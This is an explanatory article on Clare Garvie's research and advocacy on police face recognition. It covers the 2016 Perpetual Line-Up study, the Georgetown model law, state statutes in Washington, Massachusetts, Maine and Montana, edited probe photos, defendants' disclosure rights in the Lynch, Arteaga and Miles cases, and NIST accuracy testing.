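# Clare Garvie on police facial recognition: proposed rules, moratorium and bans

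## How police use face recognition, and Clare Garvie's part in the debate

Clare Garvie is a US privacy lawyer whose reports have shaped the American debate over police use of face recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes the technology as a way to identify or verify a person by analysing measurable features of the face. Verifying means checking that people are who they claim to be. Police also use the software to identify people they do not know, which is the use Garvie has written about.

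Garvie's position has changed since 2016. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (October 2016), Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle called police use of face recognition "inevitable", said they did not aim to stop it, and offered a model law that would permit it under limits. In May 2019 Garvie called for a nationwide moratorium until lawmakers adopt comprehensive rules, and wrote with Laura Moy, a Georgetown law professor, that outright bans were justified. In 2022 Garvie examined the method itself in *A Forensic Without the Science*. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, a website for lawyers, Garvie judged face recognition likely to be an unreliable source of identity evidence and thought it might be impossible to remove the risk of bias and mistakes.

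The first two positions concern who should control the tool, and when. The doubt raised in 2022 would matter even under excellent rules, because a properly authorised search can still point to the wrong person.

The Center on Privacy & Technology, a think tank at Georgetown Law in Washington, published all of these reports. According to an interview in Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L'15)* (2016), Garvie joined the center as its first law fellow after graduating from Georgetown in 2015 and became an associate in September 2016. Garvie was later promoted to senior associate, and by 2022 had moved to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) as Training and Resource Counsel. NACDL describes the job as providing training and technical help to defence lawyers whose clients face new technologies. The 2022 report suited those lawyers because it came with a brief, a motion, an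 affidavit and a sample discovery request. Garvie is now Deputy Director of Technology Law & Policy at the Policing Project, based at New York University. The Policing Project's staff page, *Clare Garvie*, also lists earlier work as an attorney advisor to the Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency.

### From probe photo to lead

A New York case shows the stages of a search. On 28 April 2017, a camera in a CVS store recorded someone reportedly stealing beer, and detectives submitted the image to the police department's face recognition system. A probe photo is an image of an unknown person that police submit for such a search. In this one, the face was partly hidden and heavily pixelated, according to the Georgetown Law news article *Clare Garvie (L'15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology* (2019).

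Face recognition software first finds the face in a picture. It then scales, rotates and aligns the face so that every face is in the same position, and extracts features it can express as numbers, such as eye position or skin texture. Finally, it compares the face with those in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. Many algorithms learn which features matter by training on pairs of photos of the same person. Garvie and colleagues explain that an algorithm whose training photos skew towards one race may therefore identify members of that race better than others.

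Most police face recognition systems return a list of candidates based on similarity scores, rather than a yes-or-no answer. The list contains either the few most similar photos or every photo that scores above a chosen threshold. A system that always returns its top few does so even if the right person isn't in the database. Garvie told Georgetown Law in 2016 that even when the right person is there, the same list could include 40 or 50 people who are completely innocent.

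In the CVS case, the first search returned no useful matches. A detective who thought the suspect looked like a well-known actor then submitted the actor's photo, and that search produced a candidate list. Garvie criticised this practice, among others, in 2019.

The New York detectives then went through the list and picked someone they believed was the suspect. Police departments and vendors present this human review as the safeguard against software error, but Garvie and colleagues found only eight systems in which specialised staff reviewed and narrowed the results. They also cited a study in which people without special training were wrong about a match half the time. A reviewer who is wrong that often adds little protection, particularly when the software has filled the list with lookalikes.

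Investigating officers are supposed to treat a face recognition result as an investigative lead, a reason to look further at someone. Many departments told Garvie in 2016 that they treated results this way and never as positive identification. Garvie worried about what officers do with a lead, since they may question the person, talk to the person's associates, or make an arrest. The CVS search ended in an arrest for petit larceny. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. That is few compared with the number of searches, since users of a single Florida system were running about 8,000 a month in 2016. But the count includes only known cases, and wrongly arrested people who never learn that police ran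 a search are unlikely to be counted.

It is also unclear how often searches succeed. In 2016 there were no public success rates for state systems. According to FBI figures, the bureau's face recognition unit ran 36,420 searches against state driver's licence and mug shot databases from August 2011 to December 2015. Only 210, or 0.6%, yielded likely candidates, and Garvie and colleagues could not find out how many of those led to an identification.

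### Four uses

The CVS search was an attempt to identify a suspect in a recorded image. Police may get such images from a security camera, a phone or a social media post, and the person shown normally does not know about the search. Garvie and colleagues compared this kind of search with the analysis of fingerprints left at a crime scene.

In a second use, police add the mug shot of a newly arrested person to their database and search it against the existing entries, which may include pictures of unidentified people from unsolved crimes. This resembles the long-standing practice of fingerprinting people at booking.

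Officers on patrol also use the technology to identify someone they have stopped who cannot or will not give a name. The officer photographs the person with a phone or tablet and gets a response almost at once. Police had no close precedent for this when it began, but it is the most open of the four uses because people can at least see that an officer is photographing them.

In real-time face surveillance, police load pictures of the people they are looking for onto a "hot list". Software compares every face that passes a camera with that list, sometimes alerting an officer nearby, so every passer-by's face is searched. In 2016 only the Los Angeles police openly claimed to do this, although four other major departments had bought such systems or expressed interest in them in writing.

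Garvie and colleagues ranked these uses by asking five questions: whether police aim the search at a particular suspect or at everybody, whether the database holds people who have been arrested or the general public, whether the person can tell they are being searched, whether the search is live or after the fact, and whether it resembles an established practice. They rated real-time face surveillance as very high risk. They rated the other three uses as moderate risk if police searched mug shots and high risk if police searched driver's licence photos.

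So a search by the same officer, with the same probe photo and software, can get a higher risk rating if the database changes. Bob Gualtieri, the sheriff of Pinellas County in Florida, whose office ran that 8,000-a-month system, defended the use of licence photos by saying that "driving is a privilege". On this view, drivers chose to hand over their photos. Garvie and her colleagues replied that people in much of rural America have little choice about getting a licence, and that people who gave a photo in order to drive did not agree to stand in a criminal line-up. The second point is stronger because it holds even for people who could manage without a car.

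Mug shot databases also include people who were never convicted. About half of the arrest records in the FBI's database did not show how the case ended. Chris Wilson, a University of South Florida student, was arrested for trespassing after a protest in February 2016, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. By then, the mug shot had probably gone into two face recognition databases, and it would stay there unless Wilson went to court to have the record expunged.

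### The legal standards

The debate uses four legal terms. Reasonable suspicion, the lower of two standards of evidence, allows an officer to briefly stop a person if specific facts suggest that the person is involved in a crime. Probable cause, which police generally need for an arrest or a search warrant, requires trustworthy facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the suspect is guilty. A court order, of which a warrant is the most familiar kind, means that a judge checks the officer's grounds before the search goes ahead.

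Brady material is evidence favourable to the accused, which prosecutors must disclose under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). A face recognition candidate list that includes several other plausible suspects might well count. Yet the public defender in Pinellas County told Garvie that the sheriff's office had never disclosed a face recognition search as Brady material. Some courts have since begun to act. In June 2026 New Jersey's highest court ruled that the state must disclose any use of the technology in its investigation of a defendant, as Lesley reports in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (2026).

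In 2016 it was unclear whether police needed any particular level of suspicion to run a face recognition search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but no court had yet decided whether face recognition counts as a search under the amendment. The Supreme Court had never formally recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in what people do in public, although five justices had shown some willingness to rethink this for location tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Legislatures do not have to wait for the courts, because they may protect privacy more strictly than the Constitution does. Garvie and colleagues addressed their main proposals to Congress and the states.

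### The 2016 study

Those proposals rested on a year of research into a subject the public knew very little about. Garvie led the effort to send 106 public records requests to state and local agencies. The team chose agencies that had visibly tried face recognition, and added the 50 largest in the country. Ninety gave some substantive reply. Fifty-two had used or acquired the technology, and eight of those had since given it up. New York's police department refused the request entirely. The team also conducted dozens of interviews with police, companies and researchers, visited two agencies, and surveyed the laws of all fifty states. They had more than 15,000 pages of records to work from, or more than 17,000 according to the press release that YubaNet (2016) carried.

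The team went looking for users, so the 52 agencies cannot be used to estimate how common face recognition was across the country. Garvie and colleagues separately estimated that 3,947 of 15,388 state and local agencies, or about one in four, had access to it. That count includes agencies that could have used another agency's system if they had asked, completed training or signed an agreement. In Pennsylvania, for example, the state system was open to all 1,020 law enforcement agencies, and officials from just over 500 used it.

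The best-known finding is that more than 117 million American adults were in databases that police could search by face. The team identified 26 states that let police run or request searches of licence photos, then added up the adult drivers in those states in 2014, who made up 48% of all American adults. Four more states may have allowed such searches, but the team could not confirm this; including them would have raised the share to 53%. A later summary, Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up*, gives the finding as "more than half", which is true only if the four unconfirmed states are included. The 117 million figure covers people whose photos police could search, whether or not they ever appeared on a candidate list.

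The team found very little regulation. No state had a comprehensive law on police face recognition. Five had restricted narrow parts of it, such as searches of body-camera recordings or drone footage, while 17 states regulated location tracking by police. None of the 52 agencies required a warrant. At least 13 required reasonable suspicion or probable cause before a search. The number may be higher, because the team could establish the legal standard at only 24 agencies. Nine of the 52 said they logged and audited officers' searches for misuse, and one, the Michigan State Police, supplied records proving that it did.

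The agencies with the most sensitive databases seemed to have the loosest rules. Of 29 agencies that searched mug shots, ten required some individual suspicion. Of 24 that searched licence photos, including the FBI, only three did. The numbers are small and many of the policies were missing, so this is only weak evidence of a pattern.

Garvie and colleagues also warned that the burden would fall most heavily on African Americans, for two reasons. The first, well supported by arrest statistics, was that high arrest rates put a disproportionate number of African Americans into mug shot databases. The second, that the algorithms were less accurate on black faces, had weaker evidence. A 2012 study with an FBI co-author had found lower accuracy, but the team acknowledged in an endnote that an earlier test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that evaluates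 these algorithms, had found five of six algorithms more accurate on black faces.

The study had quick effects. Al Franken, a Democratic senator, and Jason Chaffetz, a Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, both responded by calling for safeguards. YubaNet quotes each of them as also calling the technology useful or valuable. Chaffetz's committee later held a hearing on the FBI's searches. NIST added regular tests for demographic bias. In Vermont, the FBI had been obtaining searches of licence photos despite a state law against biometric identification of licence applicants, and the American Civil Liberties Union used the research to get the searches stopped. In Maryland, a state legislator introduced a bill based on the model law, according to Georgetown Law.

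## Court orders and limits on real-time surveillance

The Center on Privacy & Technology's 2016 *Model Face Recognition Legislation* sets stricter conditions for riskier searches. Police can search mug shots without anyone's permission, but they need a judge's order to search driver's licence photos. To scan live video, they need both an order and an emergency. Much of this structure comes from the Wiretap Act, the federal law that controls when police may listen to private conversations.

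### What each search requires

For a mug shot search, the officer needs reasonable suspicion that the person in the probe photo has committed, is committing or is about to commit an offence. This can be any criminal offence if the officer has met the person face to face, but it must be punishable by more than a year in prison if the officer only has an image.

The Center on Privacy & Technology's *Recommendations* explain this difference. A search on the street is more open, and the officer has safety reasons to identify the person. The drafters worried that an officer working unseen from a video still might use a minor offence such as jaywalking as an excuse to identify a peaceful protester or an attractive stranger.

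The model law also limits whose mug shots police can search. Every six months, the agency that keeps the database must remove photos of anyone who was released without charge, had their charges dropped by prosecutors, or was not convicted of the charged offense. Chris Wilson, the student arrested after a protest in Florida, would have had his photo removed without having to go to court. Michigan already had a similar rule. But an agency can apply such a rule only if its records show how each case ended, and many of the FBI's did not. The loose wording might also require the agency to remove the photo of someone who was charged with robbery but pleaded guilty to theft, because that person was not convicted of "the charged offense".

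Before police search licence photos, a prosecutor must apply to a judge for an order. The judge must find probable cause that the person in the probe photo has committed, is committing or is about to commit an offence on the Wiretap Act's list of serious crimes. The judge must also find that normal methods, including a mug shot search, have failed or seem unlikely to work. The order covers only the probe photos it lists, and police have at most seven days to run the search. Motor vehicle departments may not hand over their photos in bulk, because police could then search their own copy without an order. The departments must also tell licence applicants about the searches.

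According to the recommendations, some major jurisdictions already required probable cause for searches of licence photos "without apparent impediments" to police work. This suggests that police can work under that standard, but it provides little evidence about the effect of involving judges, since no agency in the 2016 study required a warrant.

Police may use real-time face surveillance only when there is immediate danger of death or serious injury. They may compare passing faces only with an "emergency watchlist" of specific people, and they need probable cause linking each person to a life-threatening offence. The prosecutor must tell the judge how many people are on the list, where the cameras will scan, and why other ways of finding these people have failed or probably would. An order lasts no more than seven days, compared with 30 for a wiretap. A judge can extend it any number of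 times, by up to seven days each time, after making the same findings again.

The drafters compared live scanning with tracking someone by GPS or phone records, which required a warrant in a growing number of jurisdictions. They thought "a simple warrant is not enough" for face recognition, because a large camera network could let the government follow anyone who goes outdoors.

### Exceptions and emergencies

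Police can search mug shots and licence photos without meeting these conditions when they are trying to identify someone who is dead or incapacitated, a crime victim they cannot identify any other way, a child named in an AMBER Alert (a public notice about an abducted child), or a person under lawful arrest. None of these searches needs a judge's approval, even afterwards. The recommendations also exempt narrow searches for identity fraud, but the model text does not.

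Police can also search licence photos before getting an order if a prosecutor decides that someone is in immediate danger and there is no time to see a judge. The officer must then apply for approval within 12 hours. The same deadline applies to emergency live scanning, whereas the Wiretap Act allows 48 hours. If the judge refuses, or the officer never applies, police must stop and destroy the information they obtained. A licence search may take only seconds, so the duty to stop achieves little. The duty to destroy the results matters more, although the officers may still remember a name.

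In the CVS beer theft, the proposed rules would allow an officer who stopped a suspect outside the store on reasonable suspicion to photograph that person and search mug shots, however small the theft. A detective with only the camera image could not search mug shots, because petit larceny carries no more than a year in jail in New York. A judge would have to refuse a search of licence photos, however clear the video, because petty theft is not on the Wiretap Act's list. Live scanning would not be allowed because nobody's life was in danger.

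If the same camera had recorded a kidnapping, the detective could search mug shots immediately. If that failed, a prosecutor could ask for an order to search licence photos, using the video to show probable cause. If the victim's life were in immediate danger, police could search first and apply for the order within 12 hours. Police could also seek an order to scan for the kidnapper at named places, such as a bus station, for up to seven days.

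Police could not scan live video for an abducted child, because the watchlist may contain only suspected offenders and the AMBER Alert exception does not extend to live video. This is probably an oversight, since many people who dislike live scanning would still accept it for this purpose.

### Remedies

The main remedy is suppression, the exclusion of evidence that police obtained unlawfully. If police break the search rules or fail to get approval after an emergency, prosecutors cannot use the search results or any evidence that came from them. An agency must also start disciplinary proceedings if serious questions arise about whether an officer broke the law on purpose.

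People subjected to an unlawful search can sue the officer or the agency. They can recover their actual losses plus any profit the violator made, or statutory damages if those are higher. Statutory damages are $500 a day or $50,000, whichever is greater, so a single unlawful search could cost $50,000. Officers have a complete defence if they relied in good faith on a court order or an emergency exception.

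Both remedies depend on people finding out about the search. The model law gives claimants two years from when they could reasonably have discovered a violation, but it does not require police to tell a suspect or defendant about a search. It relies instead on agencies to log and audit their searches, and on judges and prosecutors to report every year.

### Stricter options in the 2016 text

Garvie's later support for bans was only partly a change of position, because the model law already came with instructions for banning two kinds of search. One drafting note provides a sentence that forbids searching licence photos or collecting them in bulk, and another provides one that forbids real-time surveillance. According to both notes, a legislature wanting a "truly total ban" would also have to change the emergency exceptions.

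The recommendations also included a moratorium, or a halt until a stated condition is met. Police were not to search licence photos until their state legislature had openly debated the searches and voted to allow them. The FBI was to refrain voluntarily from these searches in states without such a law. Spivack and Garvie (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States*, call this kind of halt "directive" because the legislature must act to end it, while a "time-bound" one expires on a set date. They report that 31 states allowed police searches of licence photos, compared with the 26 confirmed in 2016, though some of that increase may reflect better information.

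None of these options would have stopped mug shot searches, which a general moratorium would.

### What four states enacted

Washington, Massachusetts, Maine and Montana have passed laws that overlap with the model. The laws differ most on the ordinary case, in which a detective has a stored image of an unknown suspect.

| Law | Who approves an ordinary search | Standard | Crimes | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
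| Washington (2020) | No outside approval | None stated | Any | Warrant, or urgent circumstances |
| Massachusetts (2020) | Court | Relevant and material to an investigation, or needed to reduce a substantial risk of harm | Any | No express rule |
| Maine (2021) | No judge; request goes through the motor vehicle bureau or State Police | Probable cause | At least a year in prison, plus some lesser offences | Covered by a general prohibition |
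| Montana (2023) | Court | Probable cause that the person is a perpetrator, victim or witness | A fixed list of serious crimes | Banned |

The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020) requires a warrant for ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and "real-time or near real-time identification". A single attempt to recognise someone does not count as ongoing surveillance, so a detective can search with a stored image without going to court. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, lists Washington among four states that require warrants, which is misleading for ordinary searches.

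Washington's law does not define "near real-time", so an officer who photographs someone on the street and gets an immediate answer might need a warrant. Requiring one would reverse the approach of the model law, which is most lenient when the person is present. Washington controls other uses mainly through publicity. Agencies must hold at least three community meetings and publish a report 90 days before they start using a system. The law has no suppression rule or right to sue, and it exempts the licensing department's system, which a separate statute governs.

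Massachusetts requires a court order for ordinary searches, but the standard is lower than probable cause. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions*, police need specific facts showing that the information would be "relevant and material" to an investigation. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) called this "an extremely low threshold" and asked for warrants based on probable cause.

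The low standard was a compromise. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Commission calls for limiting police use of facial recognition technology*, lawmakers first tried to ban police use of the technology except with a warrant in emergencies, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign that section. The final law created a commission to study the subject. A legislative committee has since backed the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), which would replace the current rules.

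Maine generally prohibits facial surveillance but allows searches to investigate serious crimes and to identify people who are dead, missing or endangered. The Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021) requires probable cause for a criminal search of any database, which is stricter than the model law's rule for mug shots. But no judge reviews the officer's grounds, and the statute does not expressly require the motor vehicle bureau or State Police to review them. Maine's remedies are similar to the model law's. Unlawful results are inadmissible, agencies must delete them, and officers may face discipline. People can also sue to stop a violation, though the section does not provide for damages.

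Montana has the strictest of the four laws. Police need a warrant for a criminal search, according to the statute reproduced by FindLaw (2024), and the crimes listed in the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* include kidnapping but not ordinary theft. The Montana Legislature's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2023) has no emergency exception. The ban also covers scanning stored video for faces on a prepared list, so police cannot avoid it by recording first and searching later. The state's motor vehicle division cannot set up face recognition without the legislature's approval, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*. That requirement is close to what Garvie's team wanted for licence photos in 2016.

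Police in Washington could run a search with the shoplifting image on their own authority, and police in Massachusetts could ask a court for an order. Maine and Montana would normally rule out the search because the crime is too minor. All four states would allow a search with the image of the kidnapper. In an emergency, only Montana would require police to get a judge's approval afterwards, within 24 hours.

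### Maryland's bill and the number of state laws

Maryland was the first test of the model law. Delegate Charles Sydnor introduced House Bill 1148 in February 2017, and HKS Spotlight's *Perpetual Line-Up* identifies it as the model legislation. The Maryland General Assembly's *Face Recognition Act* (2017) even repeats an apparent error in the model law, which gives a right to sue over "targeted continuous face recognition" although targeted and continuous searches are separate categories.

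Sydnor's bill changed several of the rules. It required probable cause even for mug shot searches, but allowed both mug shot and licence searches for any misdemeanour or felony, so a judge could have approved a licence search for the shoplifter. The bill also dropped the rule on removing photos of people who weren't convicted and extended the emergency deadline to 24 hours. But it required police to notify people arrested through a search, made some misuse a crime, and allowed live scanning for missing people, which would have covered the kidnapped child.

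The bill was withdrawn on 15 March 2017 after an unfavourable report from the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2017). Sydnor later became a senator and sponsored the bill that became Maryland's 2024 law, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024).

The number of states that limit police use of face recognition depends on what counts as a limit. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, found 15 at the end of 2024, including New Jersey, where the limit came from a court ruling. In February 2026, Jones listed 13, adding Kentucky and leaving out Illinois, Minnesota and New Jersey. Together, the two lists name 16 states, 15 of them with statutes. Some of these laws are very narrow. Those in Oregon and New Hampshire restrict face recognition only when it is used with body cameras.

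The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) also counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a higher figure of 23 states, but that figure refers to laws on how companies collect biometric data. There is still no federal counterpart to the model law, although EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* reports that Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to stop government use of face surveillance.

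### How much a court order restrains police

A wiretap takes up officers' time because someone has to listen, so police have a reason to use it sparingly even without a judge. Face recognition lacks this limit. GPB reported that before the Massachusetts law, police could get a statewide search by emailing a photo to the motor vehicle registry. When a search takes so little effort, the work of getting a court order may be the main limit on how many searches police run.

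There is little evidence on whether this happens. When EOPSS, the Massachusetts public safety office, first reported under the law, the State Police had received one request based on a court order since 1 July 2021. That request fell outside the law because police already knew who the person in the image was. EOPSS had not received any of the quarterly reports the law requires. Officers may have stopped running searches, or may have continued without reporting them.

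Judges may also reject few of the requests they receive. Laperruque argues that a warrant rule would barely hinder legitimate police work, because an image of someone committing a crime is itself probable cause. The rule would mainly block searches with no crime behind them, such as identifying everyone at a protest, which is a substantial benefit. But if Laperruque is right, limits on which crimes qualify will do more than a warrant rule to reduce the number of searches that start from an image of a crime. The model law, for example, ruled out the shoplifting search because of the type of offence.

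Montana's law leaves a gap even for protests, because police can get a warrant to identify witnesses. Laperruque warns that police could use one assault in a large crowd as a pretext for identifying dozens of people who happened to be nearby.

Requiring probable cause also does not protect the other people in the database. In testimony to Congress, the law professor Ferguson (2019) separated face surveillance without individual suspicion from face recognition used to identify a particular suspect. A licence search has elements of both, because police suspect the person in the probe photo but have no reason to suspect the millions of drivers whose photos are compared with it. A judge cannot consider those drivers one by one, so the only way to spare them the search is to leave their photos out, as the drafting note for a ban would do. The model law does make licence searches rarer by requiring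 police to try mug shots first, but more of the searches then fall on people with arrest photos, who are disproportionately African American.

A court order is also a weak protection against mistaken identity. In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, photographed a man who sold them $50 worth of crack cocaine, then searched the county's mug shots. The search returned Willie Allen Lynch and four other people. Lynch, who maintains his innocence, received an eight-year sentence, and Spivack and Garvie write that only the search tied him to the crime. The model law would have allowed this search without a judge's approval because the officers had seen a serious drug offence themselves, and a judge would have had good grounds to approve it anyway.

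Any of these rules is hard to enforce when searches are secret. Judges can report only the applications they receive, so a search without an order would appear only in the agency's own logs and audits, if at all. In 2016, few agencies said they kept them.

A legislature can reduce this problem for live video by restricting the equipment. The model law forbids police to "use or request" real-time surveillance without authority, but it lets them buy a system and keep it ready for emergencies. Once the system is in place, only obedience to the rules prevents everyday use. Montana forbids agencies to obtain, possess, contract for or use continuous surveillance, so an agency that wanted to break the law would also have to hide the purchase.

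## Disclosure to defendants and tests of accuracy

Even when a judge approves a search, the result depends on the picture police submit. In May 2019 Garvie published *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a study of those pictures based largely on police records. She reported that New York detectives had used a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson to search for the suspect in the CVS beer theft, and a photo of a New York Knicks player to search for a man wanted for assault in Brooklyn.

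### Flawed probe photos

The detectives also altered photos of real suspects, often to make them look more like mug shots. In one example they searched Google for a Black male model and pasted the model's lips over a suspect's open mouth. They replaced closed eyes with open ones, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and used an editing tool to create a left cheek and an entire chin. Sometimes they merged photos of two people who looked alike.

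Face recognition software cannot distinguish a suspect's own features from those a detective has added to a photo. Garvie gave the example of a photo showing 60% of a suspect's face, which might still produce a match with a 95% confidence score after someone filled in the rest. The score would measure how closely the matched person resembled the edited photo rather than the suspect.

A better algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because a perfect one would match Harrelson's photo only to Harrelson. The detectives got other names because the software ranks people by similarity, and they had to hope that somebody who looked like Harrelson would also be the person in the store.

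Human review also fails if the reviewer looks at the altered photo. If police have replaced the suspect's mouth with one from a photo of a model, a candidate's resemblance to that mouth is not evidence of a match, but a reviewer who sees only the edited photo will treat it as evidence. Garvie therefore recommended that reviewers use the original photo, without even colour or pose corrections. She also recommended that police follow up a candidate only if two analysts independently choose the same person, and that they discard photos below a minimum quality instead of repairing them.

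When police search with a sketch, the reviewer has no original photo to check. At least half a dozen police departments allowed such searches, although the evidence that they work is poor. In a 2013 test that Garvie cited, a commercial algorithm returned 200 candidates per search from a database of 10,000 images. The candidates included the right person 4.1% of the time for forensic sketches and 6.7% for composites. Choosing 200 images at random would have included the right person 2% of the time. Leading algorithms did better in a 2014 NIST test, placing the right person in the top 50 of 640,000 in roughly a fifth to a quarter of searches. But NIST's artist had drawn the sketches while looking at the mug shots, which police artists cannot do.

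It is unclear how many arrests began with pictures like these. From October 2011 to April 2017, New York police recorded 3,817 possible matches and 2,878 arrests. Garvie's text once calls the 3,817 "searches", but the police table counts possible matches, so the figures do not show that three-quarters of searches led to an arrest. The table lists five misidentifications, but police could count only the mistakes they discovered. By 2022 the department had stopped using Photoshop in its searches, according to Grid's *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause* (2022).

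### What defendants learn about a search

Garvie wanted the defence to receive the original probe photo, every edit made to it, the candidate list, the defendant's rank on that list, and the human review that supported the match. A lawyer with these records could show that the photo was too poor to use, or that the software had ranked somebody else higher. In a July 2019 affidavit published by NACDL (2019), Garvie went further and argued that due process requires disclosure about each step of the search, including the choice of database and algorithm.

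The 2016 model law provides for suppression of evidence but does not require notice to defendants. Even a defendant who learns of a search cannot have the evidence suppressed if police followed the search rules but identified the wrong person.

Defendants often don't find out that police used facial recognition, because police treat the result as a lead and then ask a witness to confirm it. In court, the witness appears to be the source of the identification. Rouse, in the *Denver Law Review*, calls this "witness-washing". Garvie (2023), in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, suggested that defence lawyers ask for search records whenever identity is in dispute and police have a photo or video of the suspect. Prosecutors would then have to hand over the records or deny that police ran a search. Even a successful request may produce nothing, since few agencies,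 if any, had rules for keeping the records.

Garvie argued that these records should be treated as Brady material because they may point to another suspect and may help the defence challenge a witness. An officer who picks a face from a candidate list does much the same job as an eyewitness at a photo line-up, and defendants are entitled to know about conditions that might have affected an eyewitness's choice.

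A Florida appeals court rejected the first argument in *Lynch v. State*. Willie Allen Lynch, the man convicted in the Jacksonville drug case, had asked for the photos of the other people on the candidate list. The court refused because Lynch could not show that those people looked like him. Garvie objected that he could not show this without seeing the photos. Her objection seems right. Brady covers only evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, but the court could have had a judge look at the photos before deciding that they were not material.

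The New Jersey Appellate Division took the opposite view in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a store in November 2019, a state intelligence centre ran a search with a still from the security video and found no match. An investigator there offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective made a new still and identified Arteaga as a "possible match". Two store employees, one of whom was not present during the robbery, then picked Arteaga from photo line-ups.

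Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, and prosecutors supplied two, the matched photo and the top candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the search had only provided a photo for the line-up and that the witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest. The appeals court reversed and ordered prosecutors to disclose the other items, including edited copies of the probe photo, error rates, the analyst's qualifications and the software's source code. Garvie had worked on a brief supporting Arteaga for NACDL and two privacy groups. A year later, Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) was more pessimistic about what the ruling had achieved.

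New Jersey's Supreme Court limited the effect of that ruling in June 2026. Police were investigating a murder in Jersey City, and an informant recognised a man in video from a nearby street. Police ran facial recognition searches using an Instagram photo of the man, and one search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates. No witness identified Miles as the shooter, and prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce all thirteen items from Arteaga's list.

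In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), Justice Fasciale held for a unanimous court that judges should not apply the list automatically. Prosecutors had to identify the software and show how police had used it, including the original photo, any edits and the matches. The defence would have to show a particular need for the source code or other proprietary information to get it. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) describes the ruling as requiring the state to disclose any use of the technology. The opinion is a little narrower, since it calls the basic information about the software and its use the minimum "in most cases".

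The ruling still covers nearly everything Garvie asked for in 2019. She did not ask for source code, which would do little to reveal that police had pasted a mouth into a photo or that an officer had guessed wrong. Even the state's attorney general accepted that prosecutors would be prudent to disclose the image police searched with and the matches they got.

Perritt, a law professor who opposes bans, favours this kind of disclosure because it lets defendants test the evidence while police keep a tool that could reduce wrongful accusations. But disclosure helps only after an arrest, and a defendant may spend months in jail before receiving the records. Accuracy tests are meant to prevent some wrongful arrests.

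### What accuracy tests measure

The 2016 model law required independent tests of police systems, including checks for differences in accuracy by race, sex and age. Under the accompanying recommendations, Congress would pay for more frequent NIST tests and more diverse sets of training photos. Federal money for face recognition would go only to agencies that took part in NIST's tests. Police buying a system could write accuracy targets into the contract and check that the system met them.

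The case for testing was strong. The FBI's last public figures suggested that its system included the right person in a list of 50 candidates only 86% of the time, so about one search in seven returned 50 innocent people. That result came from a database 25 times smaller than the one the FBI was using by 2016, and errors generally increase as databases grow.

Algorithms have become far more accurate since then. In NIST results from early 2025, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, the best system for searching 1.6 million mug shots missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches and produced a false match about once in 300. When comparing two mug shots, the best system in March 2026 missed one true match in 500, at a setting that would falsely match one pair in a million. Errors have fallen by about half every two years over several decades.

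These results answer much of the older criticism that the software doesn't work. They are less informative about a typical police search, because they come from mug shots, which are clear pictures of people facing the camera. When NIST used photos from a kiosk instead, the miss rate of a leading system rose about eighteenfold, to around one in 30. Images from security video can be much worse than kiosk photos.

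False match rates also depend on the threshold for similarity scores. Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief in the Miles case, explained that police may set a low threshold to make sure the candidate list is full. NIST's figure of one false match in 300 searches does not apply to a system with a threshold set that low.

Racial differences remain large in NIST's tests. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Differences in cameras and mislabelled photos may explain some of these gaps. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company put the racial gap in practice at about 1.5 times. Nobody has the large, labelled collection of surveillance images needed to determine its actual size.

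In the Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* (2022), Garvie argued more broadly that NIST tests an algorithm, while a police search also depends on the officer who chooses the photo, any edits to it, the choice of database, and the person who picks a face from the results. She called NIST's work "very, very valuable" in the interview with Grid, but could find no study that had measured how often the whole procedure identifies the right person.

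Good results from separate tests of the software and the reviewer would not fill this gap, because the two tend to make the same mistakes. Both are more likely to confuse people of the same race, sex and age. The reviewer may also see the candidates' arrest records and pick someone whose past offences fit the crime. The Federation of American Scientists cites research in which adding human judgement made the result less accurate than the software alone.

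Supporters can reply that a lead doesn't have to meet the standards for evidence in court. Police follow up anonymous tips, and nobody knows the error rate of those either. Garvie accepted that leads face a lower standard, but argued that police still need some idea of how reliable a lead is to judge how much more evidence they need. This is a good argument for measuring the procedure's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the procedure usually fails. The report bases its conclusion that face recognition is "likely" unreliable on the number of ways a search can go wrong, not on a measured error rate.

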